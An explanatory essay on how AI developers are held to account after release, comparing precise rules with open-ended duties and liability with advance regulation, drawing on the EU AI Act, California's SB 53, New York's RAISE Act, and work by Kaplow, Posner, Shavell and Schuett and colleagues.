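# Rules or judgement: how AI developers are held to account after release

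## What rules, judgement and accountability mean here

A company that builds an advanced AI model can be held to account through rules or through judgement. Legislators, officials or the company itself may set specific requirements in advance, such as running a named test, publishing a document by a given day or reporting an accident within a set number of hours. Or they may require only that the company act with reasonable care, and leave someone to judge later, from what the company did and knew, whether it took that care. Real arrangements usually mix the two. Examples include the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, the laws on the most capable models that California and New York enacted in 2025, and the safety frameworks in which large developers explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their own models. Some of the requirements in these texts could be enforced with a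 checklist, while the rest need someone to weigh the facts.

The choice matters most once a model is in use, because people then put it to purposes that nobody tested.

### Developers, deployers and release

The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it to use in a product or an organisation, as a hospital does when it runs an assistant on its website. One company can be both. Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, so a developer has not released a model that only its own staff use.

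EU and Californian law use "deploy" differently. In the EU AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the developer is normally the "provider", release is "placing on the market", and the "deployer" is whoever uses the system under its own authority for something other than private purposes. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model (a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) when it makes the model available to a third party. The text of the statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, so early access for a testing group does not count as deployment.

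### Rules and open-ended duties

A rule is a requirement whose content is fixed before anyone acts. The usual example is "Drive no faster than 55 miles per hour." A police officer needs only a radar reading to apply it; fog, traffic and the driver's reasons make no difference. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is an open-ended duty. It is just as binding, but nobody knows exactly what it required on a particular night until someone has considered the road, the weather and the traffic and reached a judgement. A driver doing 50 in thick fog obeys the rule but probably breaches the duty, while a driver doing 60 on a dry, empty road breaks the rule but may well meet the duty.

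In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from open-ended duties by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what an open-ended duty requires afterwards. This timing affects who bears the cost of working out what the law demands, and therefore how precise a requirement should be.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a matching pair of examples for AI. A regulator could require that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", or it could require developers to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and SB 53 illustrates the middle. It requires each large developer to publish a framework covering ten listed subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's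 capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It is easy to check whether a company has published the framework, but the statute lets the company decide where the thresholds should lie.

Oversight is judgement-based when a company, an official or a court weighs the particular facts instead of applying a fixed test. The term covers both a chief executive deciding whether a model is fit to release and a judge deciding, two years later, whether that decision was careless.

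Legal theorists use "standard" to mean an open-ended duty, as in the "standard of care" in negligence law. Engineers, companies and most policy writers mean nearly the reverse. An industry "safety standard" is typically a technical document that specifies what to measure and how, so it is a collection of rules. People who call for "clear safety standards" for AI are almost always asking for rules. The EU AI Act relies on technical standards of this kind, and a developer that follows the official "harmonised standards" is presumed to comply with the Act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) accordingly describes the Act as "standards-based regulation" and criticises its "detailed specification of governance and oversight processes". A legal theorist who read only the label would expect a law with very little detail.

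### Three questions that people run together

A legislature regulating AI could make three choices separately: how precise a requirement is, whether to enforce it before or after harm, and who sets and judges it. Arguments about AI regulation tend to combine these choices. One side wants precise requirements that officials enforce before anything goes wrong, while the other prefers a general duty of care that courts apply after someone has been hurt.

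Drafters argue most openly about precision. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the amendments she signed in March 2026 met the objection by aligning the Act with California's. They take effect on 1 January 2027. Precision is also different from length. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when someone supplies that detail. A single speed limit is a rule, and so is a three-page table of limits for lorries, rain and school hours.

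All enforcement comes after somebody has done something, so the distinction in timing is whether an authority has to wait until someone is harmed. Police can fine a driver for speeding even if there was no crash, but a negligence claim, which seeks compensation for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, requires harm to have occurred. Precise and vague requirements can each be enforced before or after harm, and AI law already has examples of all four combinations.

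| | Enforceable before harm | Applied after harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise rule** | Publish a transparency report no later than the day of release (California) | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it (California) |
| **Open-ended duty** | Decide before release whether the model's systemic risks are "acceptable" (EU Code of Practice) | Show that the company took the care a reasonable AI developer would have taken (a negligence suit) |

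Both Californian duties come from SB 53. The transparency report must state, among other things, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer that fails to publish it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, even if the model never hurts anybody. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces the same maximum penalty, but that duty arises only after something has happened, in most of the listed cases a death or an injury. The reporting deadline is a choice, and other rules set it differently. New York chose 72 hours (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the EU's Code of Practice sets between 2 and 15 days depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

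That Code is a voluntary document that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, combines an open-ended duty with oversight that does not have to wait for an injury, which is the least familiar combination in the table. Before placing a model on the market, a company that has signed the Code must identify and analyse the systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks specific to the most capable models) and determine whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess again. The company has to write and justify its own criteria for "acceptable", so the duty starts open-ended and becomes more like a rule as the company fills it in. The company must also tell the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body, what it has done. The Commission's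 powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A negligence suit raises a similar question after someone has been harmed. *Operational Agency* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, proposes that courts measure a company against a "reasonable AI developer", a prudent expert in the field. Courts would treat the company's design choices as the evidence: whether its safeguards were brittle or robust, whether it built in human oversight, and what constraints it chose in training. Whether societies should rely mainly on such suits or on regulation in advance is a separate question that the table does not settle.

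Schuett and colleagues treat who specifies a requirement as a separate choice from how specific it should be, and California's SB 53 shows why that is sensible. Each company writes its own safety framework, but a large developer that breaks its framework violates the statute and is liable for a civil penalty. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the size of the penalty depends on how severe the breach was. California therefore regulates frontier AI while leaving part of the job to the companies, since they write the requirements and the state enforces them. New York also involves a regulator, giving its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules.

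### Accountability

Much of the recent writing on AI accountability starts from a definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, was studying EU institutions and complained that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed it to a relationship with four parts: somebody has to explain and justify their conduct; they owe that account to a person or body entitled to ask for it, which Bovens calls a forum; the forum can question them and pass judgement; and they may face consequences. An arrangement that lacks any of these parts may still be useful, but it falls short of accountability.

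Scholars disagree about the last part. Some would count reporting and debate as enough, but Bovens argued that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. He required only that a sanction be possible, so an official who is never punished can still be accountable. The sanction also does not have to come from the body that asks the questions. Ombudsmen in many countries can investigate and criticise but have to leave enforcement to others. Similarly, California's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews the incident reports, while the Attorney General has the power to seek a penalty.

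Transparency supplies only the first part, the account. When a developer publishes a long document about a new model's test results, outsiders learn a great deal and some will criticise it publicly, but none of them can require the company to answer. Bovens treats openness as a prerequisite for accountability because a forum needs information, and SB 53's findings similarly state that greater transparency "can also advance accountability". The statute also provides for enforcement, but only for certain failings. A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or report as required, misleads the public about the risks or its own compliance, or departs from its framework. Causing harm is not in itself grounds for a penalty under SB 53, so anyone who wants an answer for harm has to look to other law, which the statute expressly leaves in place.

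*LAAF* (2026), which proposes an accountability scheme for applications built on language models, makes explicit what Bovens's definition only implies, that the forum needs a standard to judge conduct against. That standard can be either a rule or an open-ended duty. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies a similar test to AI systems themselves and finds that too often people cannot question them, let alone sanction them. That is a fair reason to focus on the developer instead of the model, because the developer has managers who can give evidence and money to lose.

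Accountability in this sense always concerns past conduct, but that conduct need not have caused harm. An official can call a company to account for a release decision the morning after, even if nobody has been injured. Consulting the public before release may be worthwhile, but it is not accountability in this sense.

### The medicine case

An invented example shows the difference. A developer releases an AI assistant directly to the public after it passes every test listed in its safety plan. Two months after release, complaints begin to arrive that the assistant encourages some users to stop taking prescribed medicine. No test in the plan covered this behaviour. In the fifth month after release, the developer takes corrective action, which means warning people, changing, restricting or withdrawing the model, or repairing the damage.

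A person checking compliance with rules would ask whether the developer ran all the tests, whether it released the same version it tested, whether the results met the pass marks and whether the required documents came out on time. Here the answer to each question is yes. Whether anyone had to file an incident report depends on which law applies. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving particular conduct such as expert help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. Bad medical advice given to one person at a time falls outside that definition, so the checker would find no breach of the Californian statute. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, as a malfunction or incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death or to serious harm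 to someone's health. One patient who has a stroke after giving up a blood thinner could be enough.

Someone judging the developer's conduct would first ask whether a careful developer would have foreseen, before release, that people would ask a general-purpose assistant about their medicines, as they do all the time, and how much a test would have cost. They would then ask where the complaints went, who read them, when they reached somebody with the authority to change the model, and what that person did. Three months spent reproducing a rare fault, with users already warned, would be judged less harshly than three months in which the complaints sat in a support queue. The passed tests would still count as evidence of care, but they wouldn't decide the matter. A judge might well excuse the release and condemn the delay. The developer could fairly reply that, in month two, it had no way to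 look up how long it was allowed to take.

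## How precise a safety requirement should be

With a fixed deadline for acting on complaints, the developer in the medicine example would have known how long it had. But someone would first have had to choose that deadline, and a sensible one for bad medical advice might be a poor one for faulty computer code. Kaplow's 1992 article is about when that work is worth doing in advance.

### When a rule pays for itself

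Kaplow starts by comparing the costs of rules and open-ended duties. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to study the conduct and settle the details before anyone acts. An open-ended duty costs more to use, because each company has to work out what it requires, probably with a lawyer's help, and a court or official has to work it out again when judging what the company did. Lawmakers draft a rule once, but the cost of interpreting a duty recurs with every case, so a rule makes more sense the more often the same situation arises. Rules also tend to have more effect on behaviour, since people who can cheaply find out what is required are more likely to do it.

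Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, reduces the simplest version of this to a comparison between two quantities. One is the one-time cost of making the rule. The other is the cost of judging a case under the open-ended duty, multiplied by the expected number of cases. Applying a rule costs something too, so the comparison should use the difference between the two. A rule is then the cheaper choice when:

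extra drafting cost < number of decisions × saving per decision

A "decision" here is any occasion when someone, such as a company before a release or a judge after an accident, has to work out what the requirement means.

Suppose a regulator could either require "adequate testing" for biological weapons risks or spend an extra $5 million writing a detailed test protocol. If the protocol saves $100,000 in lawyers', experts' and officials' time whenever someone has to decide whether a model has passed, it pays for itself after 50 decisions. A speed limit on a busy road would be applied to 50 drivers within minutes, but reaching 50 decisions about frontier AI models might take years. If five developers each release four models a year, and each release involves one decision, the fiftieth comes halfway through the third year.

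Suppose models change so fast that the protocol is useless after 20 decisions. It has saved $2 million and cost $5 million, a loss of $3 million. To break even, it would have to save $250,000 per decision. Writing a new protocol from scratch each year would lose another $3 million a year, but revising the old one may be cheaper. If a revision costs $1.5 million and also lasts for 20 decisions, it saves $500,000 more than it costs, and six such revisions would make up the loss on the original.

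Rapid change is an argument for rules that somebody can revise easily, as well as for having fewer rules. On who should write the details, Schuett and colleagues point out that legislation usually takes longest to amend, but voluntary technical standards can also be slow, particularly when many parties have to agree.

The figures above are invented, and Posner doubts that lawmakers could find the real ones. They would need to estimate the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the alternative, the price of legal advice, and the chance of an accident with and without that advice. A study thorough enough to produce these estimates would probably also show what the rule should be, so lawmakers could simply enact it. If they wanted a cheaper study, they would have to decide how much to spend on choosing what to study, and that decision would raise the same problem again. In practice,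 Posner argues, legislatures mostly imitate earlier law. New York's decision to bring its AI statute into line with California's fits that description fairly well. The formula is still useful, as Posner accepts, for showing which facts matter, even when nobody can fill in the numbers.

### How rules miss their target

The calculation so far assumes that the rule and the duty would lead to equally good conduct, but often they won't. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that pose no problem and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do.

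Computing thresholds can cover large models that are harmless and miss smaller ones that are dangerous because they were built with better methods. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the EU threshold and below California's, though it is equally dangerous in both places. Schuett and colleagues write that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk. They suggest using the threshold as a first filter, after which the developer has to assess the model itself.

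Another term in the formula accounts for poor fit. If the protocol saves $100,000 per decision but its mistakes cause an average of $60,000 more harm than the duty's would, the net saving is $40,000 and the break-even point rises from 50 decisions to 125. If the extra harm exceeds $100,000, the protocol never breaks even.

Some of the misfit comes from how companies respond to rules. A company that treats them as a checklist runs the listed tests and stops thinking about what else could go wrong, which is one way to end up with the medicine case. A company that games a rule tries to meet its wording while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and cut emissions during it. A company's own capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's, create a similar temptation,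 because a lot can depend on whether staff conclude that a model has crossed one.

The precision of a requirement also affects who is responsible for a failure. If a developer follows every rule and people still get hurt, the blame falls largely on whoever wrote the rules. An open-ended duty shifts much of the responsibility to the developer, although Schuett and colleagues warn that this can leave gaps in accountability.

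### What goes wrong with open-ended duties

A company that does not know how "reasonable" will be interpreted has to guess. Cautious companies may do more than the duty requires, perhaps holding back a useful model, while bolder ones do less. The duty then weighs most on the cautious companies, which had the least need of it.

Hindsight makes the guess harder. A court looking at a release two years later knows which of many possible failures happened, and that failure will seem more obvious than it did to staff who were worrying about all of them. A developer can partly protect itself by recording what it knew at the time and why it chose as it did.

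Different judges and officials may also reach different conclusions on the same facts. Schuett and colleagues list regulatory bias and arbitrariness among the risks. Discretion also lets a regulator treat a company with a good record more leniently, which is sensible or unfair depending on how the regulator uses it.

A less obvious weakness is that companies may know more than the regulator about their own costs. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) mathematically models a regulator that knows how much society would gain from a precaution but not how much it would cost each firm. Under a rule, the regulator has to set the requirement in advance, using its best estimate. Under an open-ended duty, firms act first, and the regulator infers something about their costs from what they do before settling what it will require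 of everyone. Firms that did too little then have to make changes, at extra expense.

This can work well when there are many small firms. No single firm can sway the outcome, so the regulator can learn from how firms actually behave and set a better requirement than it could have at the start. The advantage is greatest when the regulator is very unsure about costs and firms can adjust cheaply.

A single large firm has a reason to mislead the regulator. Suppose a safeguard is worth $75 million to the public and would cost the firm either $10 million or $100 million to build in from the start, but only the firm knows which. Fitting it later adds $70 million. If the regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the firm's cost is low, the expected cost of building it in from the start is $28 million, and a rule requiring the safeguard is clearly worthwhile. Under an open-ended duty, the firm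 can leave the safeguard out. By the time the regulator looks, installing it would cost at least $80 million, more than the benefit. The firm knows in advance that a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will not require it at that point.

The figures are illustrative, but the result comes from the model. Kotowski and colleagues call it a credibility problem. It does not always arise when there is one large firm. If later changes are moderately expensive, the firm may take the precaution at the outset for fear of having to add it later, and an open-ended duty can then work better than a rule.

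The article's running example is the capital that banks must hold, but it is purely theoretical and offers no evidence about how bank regulation has performed. It also assumes that firms always obey rules and that the regulator aims only to maximise net benefits. It is still relevant to frontier AI, where a few companies dominate and the cost of late changes varies greatly. A developer can fairly easily add a filter to a hosted chatbot after release. Retraining the model costs much more, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), it can't recall every copy. The argument for setting a firm rule in advance is therefore strongest where a developer cannot easily undo its choice.

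### Starting loose and tightening later

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with open-ended duties, which they call "principles", and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. A law might first require developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Their recommendation is conditional on regulators and independent third parties closely monitoring how developers interpret the duty, and on governments urgently building the expertise to do so.

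They have intensive oversight in mind. Before release, developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators would have powers to investigate and to correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. Outside auditors would test models and check whether companies had followed their own policies. A government that enacted only the vague duty would not be following the proposal.

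The recommended precision also varies by requirement. Schuett and colleagues took nine safety practices from a paper the British government published before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. For each practice, they asked how well people understood the risk, whether anyone knew how to reduce it, and who had the expertise to write the details. They stress that their recommendations are uncertain.

| Practice | How precise for now | Main reason |
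|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Loose | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Loose | The science is young, and the best way to test differs between models |
| Reporting information about models | Quite precise | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
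| Security against theft and leaks | In between | Security experts know a lot, but attacks specific to AI are less well understood |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Precise for ordinary software, looser for AI | Software companies already have established practices |
| Labels and watermarks for AI-generated material | Fairly precise, with looser parts | Standards from other fields can be adapted, but new problems need new ones |
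| Research into AI risks | Loose | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Loose | The best techniques keep changing |
| Checks on training data | Loose | Nobody knows the full range of risks that a dataset could pose |

The reasons for precision differ from row to row. For software vulnerabilities, companies have already learned what works. They protect people who report flaws, tell them which flaws qualify for a reward, and let them publish after a set number of days, which pushes the company to fix the flaw quickly. Applying the same deadline to AI models might do harm, because publishing a flaw that nobody knows how to fix could be dangerous. Requirements for reporting about models can be precise because it is relatively clear what to ask for, and companies that want to protect their intellectual property would use any vagueness to disclose less.

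### The seven assumptions in 2026

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues set out seven assumptions behind their advice and accepted that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of them proved wrong.

They assumed that the risks were poorly understood and changing quickly, which still looks right. In 2024 they mentioned a "potential proliferation of AI agents", systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. By 2026 agents were ordinary commercial products, and a test protocol that covered only a chatbot's answers would have missed much of what agents do.

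They also assumed that many safety practices were immature, and described testing models as more art than science. Californian and European drafters have since left companies to write their own risk thresholds, which suggests that there was still no agreed figure to put into law. This is weak evidence, because companies like that freedom and drafters may have conceded it to them. Reporting has matured faster, and the drafters did write rules for it.

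Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, since developers employ many of the leading researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which they credit to OpenAI. But this assumption has the least support of any in the paper, and the paper's own footnotes contain counterexamples. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, first developed the idea of a policy that ties safeguards to capabilities, and Anthropic based its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Outsiders can evidently devise good practices, though they may need a developer's help to try them on an unreleased model.

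The assumption that developers' incentives diverge from the public's is hard to dispute. A developer that releases early keeps the extra sales, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. Lawsuits and loss of reputation reduce this divergence but don't eliminate it. Schuett and colleagues concede, however, that this doesn't settle the choice between vague duties and precise rules. A company that can't be trusted to interpret a vague duty can't be trusted to follow the spirit of a precise rule either. The divergence is a reason to supervise developers closely under either approach.

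They also assumed that regulators lack expertise and information, which still seems true in the American states. California's emergency services office and Attorney General, like New York's financial regulator, can tell whether a report arrived on time, but judging whether a new model's safeguards are good enough takes a different skill. The EU at least has an AI Office set up to make such judgements.

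A related assumption is that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since people can judge work they could not have produced themselves. But regulators depend on the company for most of the evidence, because it has the model and usually the test results. There is also very little experience to draw on, as the Commission's main powers over the most advanced models were due to begin only in August 2026. California has barely tried the idea, since it can penalise a company for departing from its safety framework but not for writing a weak one.

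Finally, Schuett and colleagues assumed that frontier developers could cope with legal uncertainty because there were only a handful of them and they were worth billions. These companies can certainly afford the lawyers, but Kotowski and colleagues expect firms in this kind of market, with a few very large companies, to act strategically to soften an open-ended duty.

Together, the assumptions still support loose requirements for testing and risk thresholds. They give less support to making every requirement loose, because the proposal depends on expert supervision, which most of the responsible authorities have yet to show they can provide. Kotowski and colleagues suggest a compromise that would help, in which a rule first excludes the least careful options and an open-ended duty governs the choice among the rest. For AI, a fixed minimum might require developers to test before release, keep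 the results and give officials access to them, while the duty would determine how much testing was enough.

### What happened in other industries

American nuclear regulators began with rules, imposing specific requirements on power plants that were meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. According to Schuett and colleagues, these requirements failed to prevent major accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the industry considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards a looser approach.

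This is good evidence that detailed rules written by experts can be expensive and incomplete. It gives little support for starting with loose rules, since the regulators did the opposite. They also had an advantage that AI regulators lack, because the US military had developed the technology and the government initially knew more about it than the industry did.

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with looser performance requirements, such as keeping out water, and let builders decide how to meet them. Councils or private certifiers approved the work. Over the next decade or so, builders put up thousands of homes that let in rain, and many of the timber frames rotted. An official inquiry in 2002 found failures throughout the system, from design to inspection. Parliament passed a new Building Act in 2004, which introduced licences for builders and accreditation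 for the authorities that approve building work.

New Zealand had loose requirements and weak inspection at the same time, so it is difficult to say how much of the damage each caused. The case does support the conditions that Schuett and colleagues attach to their proposal, since builders were free to try new methods and too few people could tell whether those methods worked. Once the leaks appeared, New Zealand could go back to more detailed guidance because builders already knew how to keep rain out of a house. AI regulators will find this remedy harder to copy because they have no such body of proven practice.

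## Preventing harm in advance or paying for it afterwards

A government with no proven practice to write into its rules could rely more on lawsuits. A developer that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent that damage, even if no official has told it how. In the 1980s Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, worked out when the threat of lawsuits is enough and when the state should step in beforehand. He uses "liability" to mean a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, and "regulation" to mean a requirement that a company must meet before it may carry on an activity, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

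### Who knows, who can pay, who gets sued and what it costs

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between liability and regulation on four factors: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Someone felling a tree knows far more than any official about whether it will hit the neighbour's garage. Liability leaves the decision to the person who knows more. AI developers likewise know more than officials about most of their models' risks, which favours liability. Officials may still know more about some dangers, such as which groups are trying to make a biological weapon, or which faults several developers have each reported in confidence. For some harms, nobody knows much at release, but the threat of having to pay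 damages at least gives the developer a reason to investigate.

Developers' ability to pay favours compensation afterwards for some harms and prevention in advance for others. A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full the damages a court might award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person would pay no more for the accident than for one that caused $30,000 of harm. Large firms can be in the same position, since the harm from a widely used drug with bad side effects could exceed even a big manufacturer's assets. The richest AI developers could compensate a few hundred injured patients, but none could pay for a pandemic. Smaller companies that build products on their models may be unable to compensate even the patients. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes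 AI legal services as a classic case, because early-stage companies with little money often provide them, and many also limit their liability by contract.

Whether anyone would sue depends heavily on the kind of harm. A patient with a saved conversation and a hospital record has reasonable initial evidence for a case, but someone who pays slightly too much for insurance because of a biased model may never find out.

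Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after somebody is harmed, while inspectors have to check careful and careless companies alike. For the same reason, Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, courts can afford to examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. But each case is expensive, and Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Waiting for harm would save little with frontier developers, because there are only a handful to supervise and a trial about how a company trained its model would need costly experts on both sides. The saving is larger with the many companies that use these models.

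Taken together, the four facts favour liability for common, traceable harms that a developer can afford to pay for, and regulation for catastrophes.

### Why a developer skips a precaution worth taking

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the weakness of liability into algebra. Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society wants the level of spending that minimises the cost of precautions plus expected harm:

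x + p(x) × h

The company pays for an accident only if somebody sues, which happens with probability q, and it can't pay more than its assets, y. So it minimises something smaller:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The last term is the harm or the assets, whichever is less. The formula assumes that the company pays whenever it causes harm and somebody sues. Under negligence law the shortfall is smaller, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing.

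Suppose an accident with an AI model would do $10 billion of harm. The developer has $2 billion, and there is a 50% chance that anyone would sue successfully. A $50 million precaution would lower the probability of the accident by one percentage point.

Value to society: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

Value to the developer: 1% × ½ × $2 billion = $10 million

The precaution is worth twice what it costs, but the developer would be spending $50 million to save $10 million, so it skips it.

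Making a lawsuit certain would raise the developer's saving only to $20 million. If the developer instead had $10 billion in assets and the chance of a lawsuit remained one in two, the saving would rise to $50 million, which equals the cost of the precaution. Courts can make up for missing lawsuits by increasing the damages in the cases they hear. If only half of accidents lead to payment, doubling the award to $20 billion would restore the full incentive for a developer with $20 billion in assets, but it would not change the incentive for one with $2 billion.

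The same weakness affects a company's decision whether to release the model at all. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it could never lose more than its assets. In the AI example, suppose the developer takes the precaution and a 2% chance of an accident remains. Expected harm is then $200 million, but the developer's expected payment is $20 million. If release would earn it $150 million after its other costs, and nobody else benefits, it will go ahead even though society loses $50 million on average. Safety rules don't fully solve this problem either, because a company that obeys them pays nothing for the risk that remains.

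The remedies in Shavell's 1986 article all have drawbacks. Lawmakers could require a minimum level of assets, but that would exclude some companies that ought to operate. A chemical plant might be capable of an accident costing several million dollars, yet have expected losses of only $100,000 because accidents are so unlikely. An owner willing to pay $100,000 for that risk should be able to run the plant, but a $2 million asset requirement could prevent it. Making a parent company pay for its subsidiary works if the parent has money and control. Prison can deter managers whose company has nothing left to lose, but it is costly for society. Lawmakers could also make insurance compulsory, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers' influence over AI developers can extend only as far as the developers' liability.

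### Why a regulator misses too

A regulator can require the $50 million precaution regardless of how much money the developer has, but it has difficulty knowing which developers should take it. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows the range of risks across an industry but can't tell which company poses which risk, so it sets one standard suited to the average risk.

Suppose two developers look alike to the regulator. An accident would cost $2 billion with one developer's model and $18 billion with the other's, an average of $10 billion. The regulator requires both to take the $50 million precaution because it is worth $100 million on average. For the safer developer it is worth only $20 million, so the rule wastes $30 million. A second precaution would cost $120 million and reduce the probability of an accident by another percentage point. The regulator doesn't require it because it too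 is worth only $100 million on average. For the more dangerous developer it would have been worth $180 million, so the public loses the $60 million difference.

Liability could do better here if both developers could pay damages in full. With an 80% chance of being sued, the dangerous developer would save $144 million in expected damages from each precaution and would take both. The safer one would save only $16 million from each and would rightly take neither. The government would not need to know which developer was more dangerous. But if each developer had only $2 billion, the dangerous one would also save just $16 million per precaution and take neither, and the regulator's crude rule would be much better than nothing.

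### Using both, and how strict to be

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better, because each fails for a different reason. Regulation sets a minimum that even a company with no money has to meet. Liability then gives the more dangerous companies a reason to go further. The minimum can therefore be lower than under regulation alone, which spares the safer companies some unnecessary expense.

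Shavell illustrates this with companies whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 in harm. The right amount to spend on care ranges from about $69 for the least dangerous company to about $92 for the most dangerous. If regulation were the only safeguard, the best rule would require every company to spend $86.12, the right amount for a company that might cause the average harm of $55,000. If companies can also be sued, the best requirement depends on how much they have to fear from a lawsuit.

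| Company's assets | Chance of suit | Better method if only one is available | Best standard when using both | Companies that spend more only because of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that might cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that might cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All of them |

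In the last case, the threat of a lawsuit would never lead a company to spend more than about $80. The standard requires more than that, so liability adds nothing and the regulator can't safely relax the standard.

The possibility of lawsuits is therefore a reason for lighter regulation only where those lawsuits would make companies pay. For bad medical advice to identifiable patients, a modest requirement to test and keep records could be enough, because the threat of lawsuits would also give developers a reason to take care. For a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, the requirement should be about as strict as if nobody could sue. California's SB 53 roughly follows this division, but it lets developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. On Shavell's reasoning, this lets companies decide how strict the rule is for the harms where liability gives them the least reason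 to be strict.

The combination also depends on the legal principle, noted by Shavell, that obeying a regulation doesn't normally protect a company from liability. The developer in the medicine case had passed all its tests and could still face a claim. If passing them were a complete defence, no developer would gain from doing more, and the regulator would have to return to the higher standard.

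A regulator should be stricter when it knows about a danger that companies underestimate. Shavell extends his example by adding an amount of harm that only the regulator can observe, which is either nothing, $10,000 or $20,000. Companies assume the average, $10,000. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard is $70 if they are right and $81 if the true figure is $20,000. If the true figure is nothing, no standard is needed, because the companies' overestimate already makes them careful enough. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't simply tell companies the figure, because some information is too complex or technical to pass on. Secret intelligence about weapons would raise a similar problem for AI.

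Richard Posner's *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)* (2010) compares how American law handles drugs and surgery. A drug can injure millions of people, and its maker can test it before sale, so the law relies mainly on approval in advance. A surgeon's mistake injures one patient, and no agency could approve every operation, so the law relies mainly on malpractice suits. An AI assistant can reach as many people as a drug, but like a surgeon it deals with a new situation each time. It is therefore reasonable to test a model for severe or common failures before release, and to rely on liability for harm done in individual conversations.

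### Irreversible, scattered and untraceable harm

Shavell's formula treats harm as a sum of money that somebody could in principle repay. Money can't undo a death or bring back an extinct species, and Richard Posner calls economists' estimates of such losses crude approximations at best. If the loss is prevented, no court has to value it, although the regulator still needs an estimate to decide how much prevention is worth. A developer's incentive to prevent harm also stops growing once the harm exceeds its assets. If the accident in the earlier example cost $1 trillion, the $50 million precaution would be worth $10 billion to society but only $10 million to the developer.

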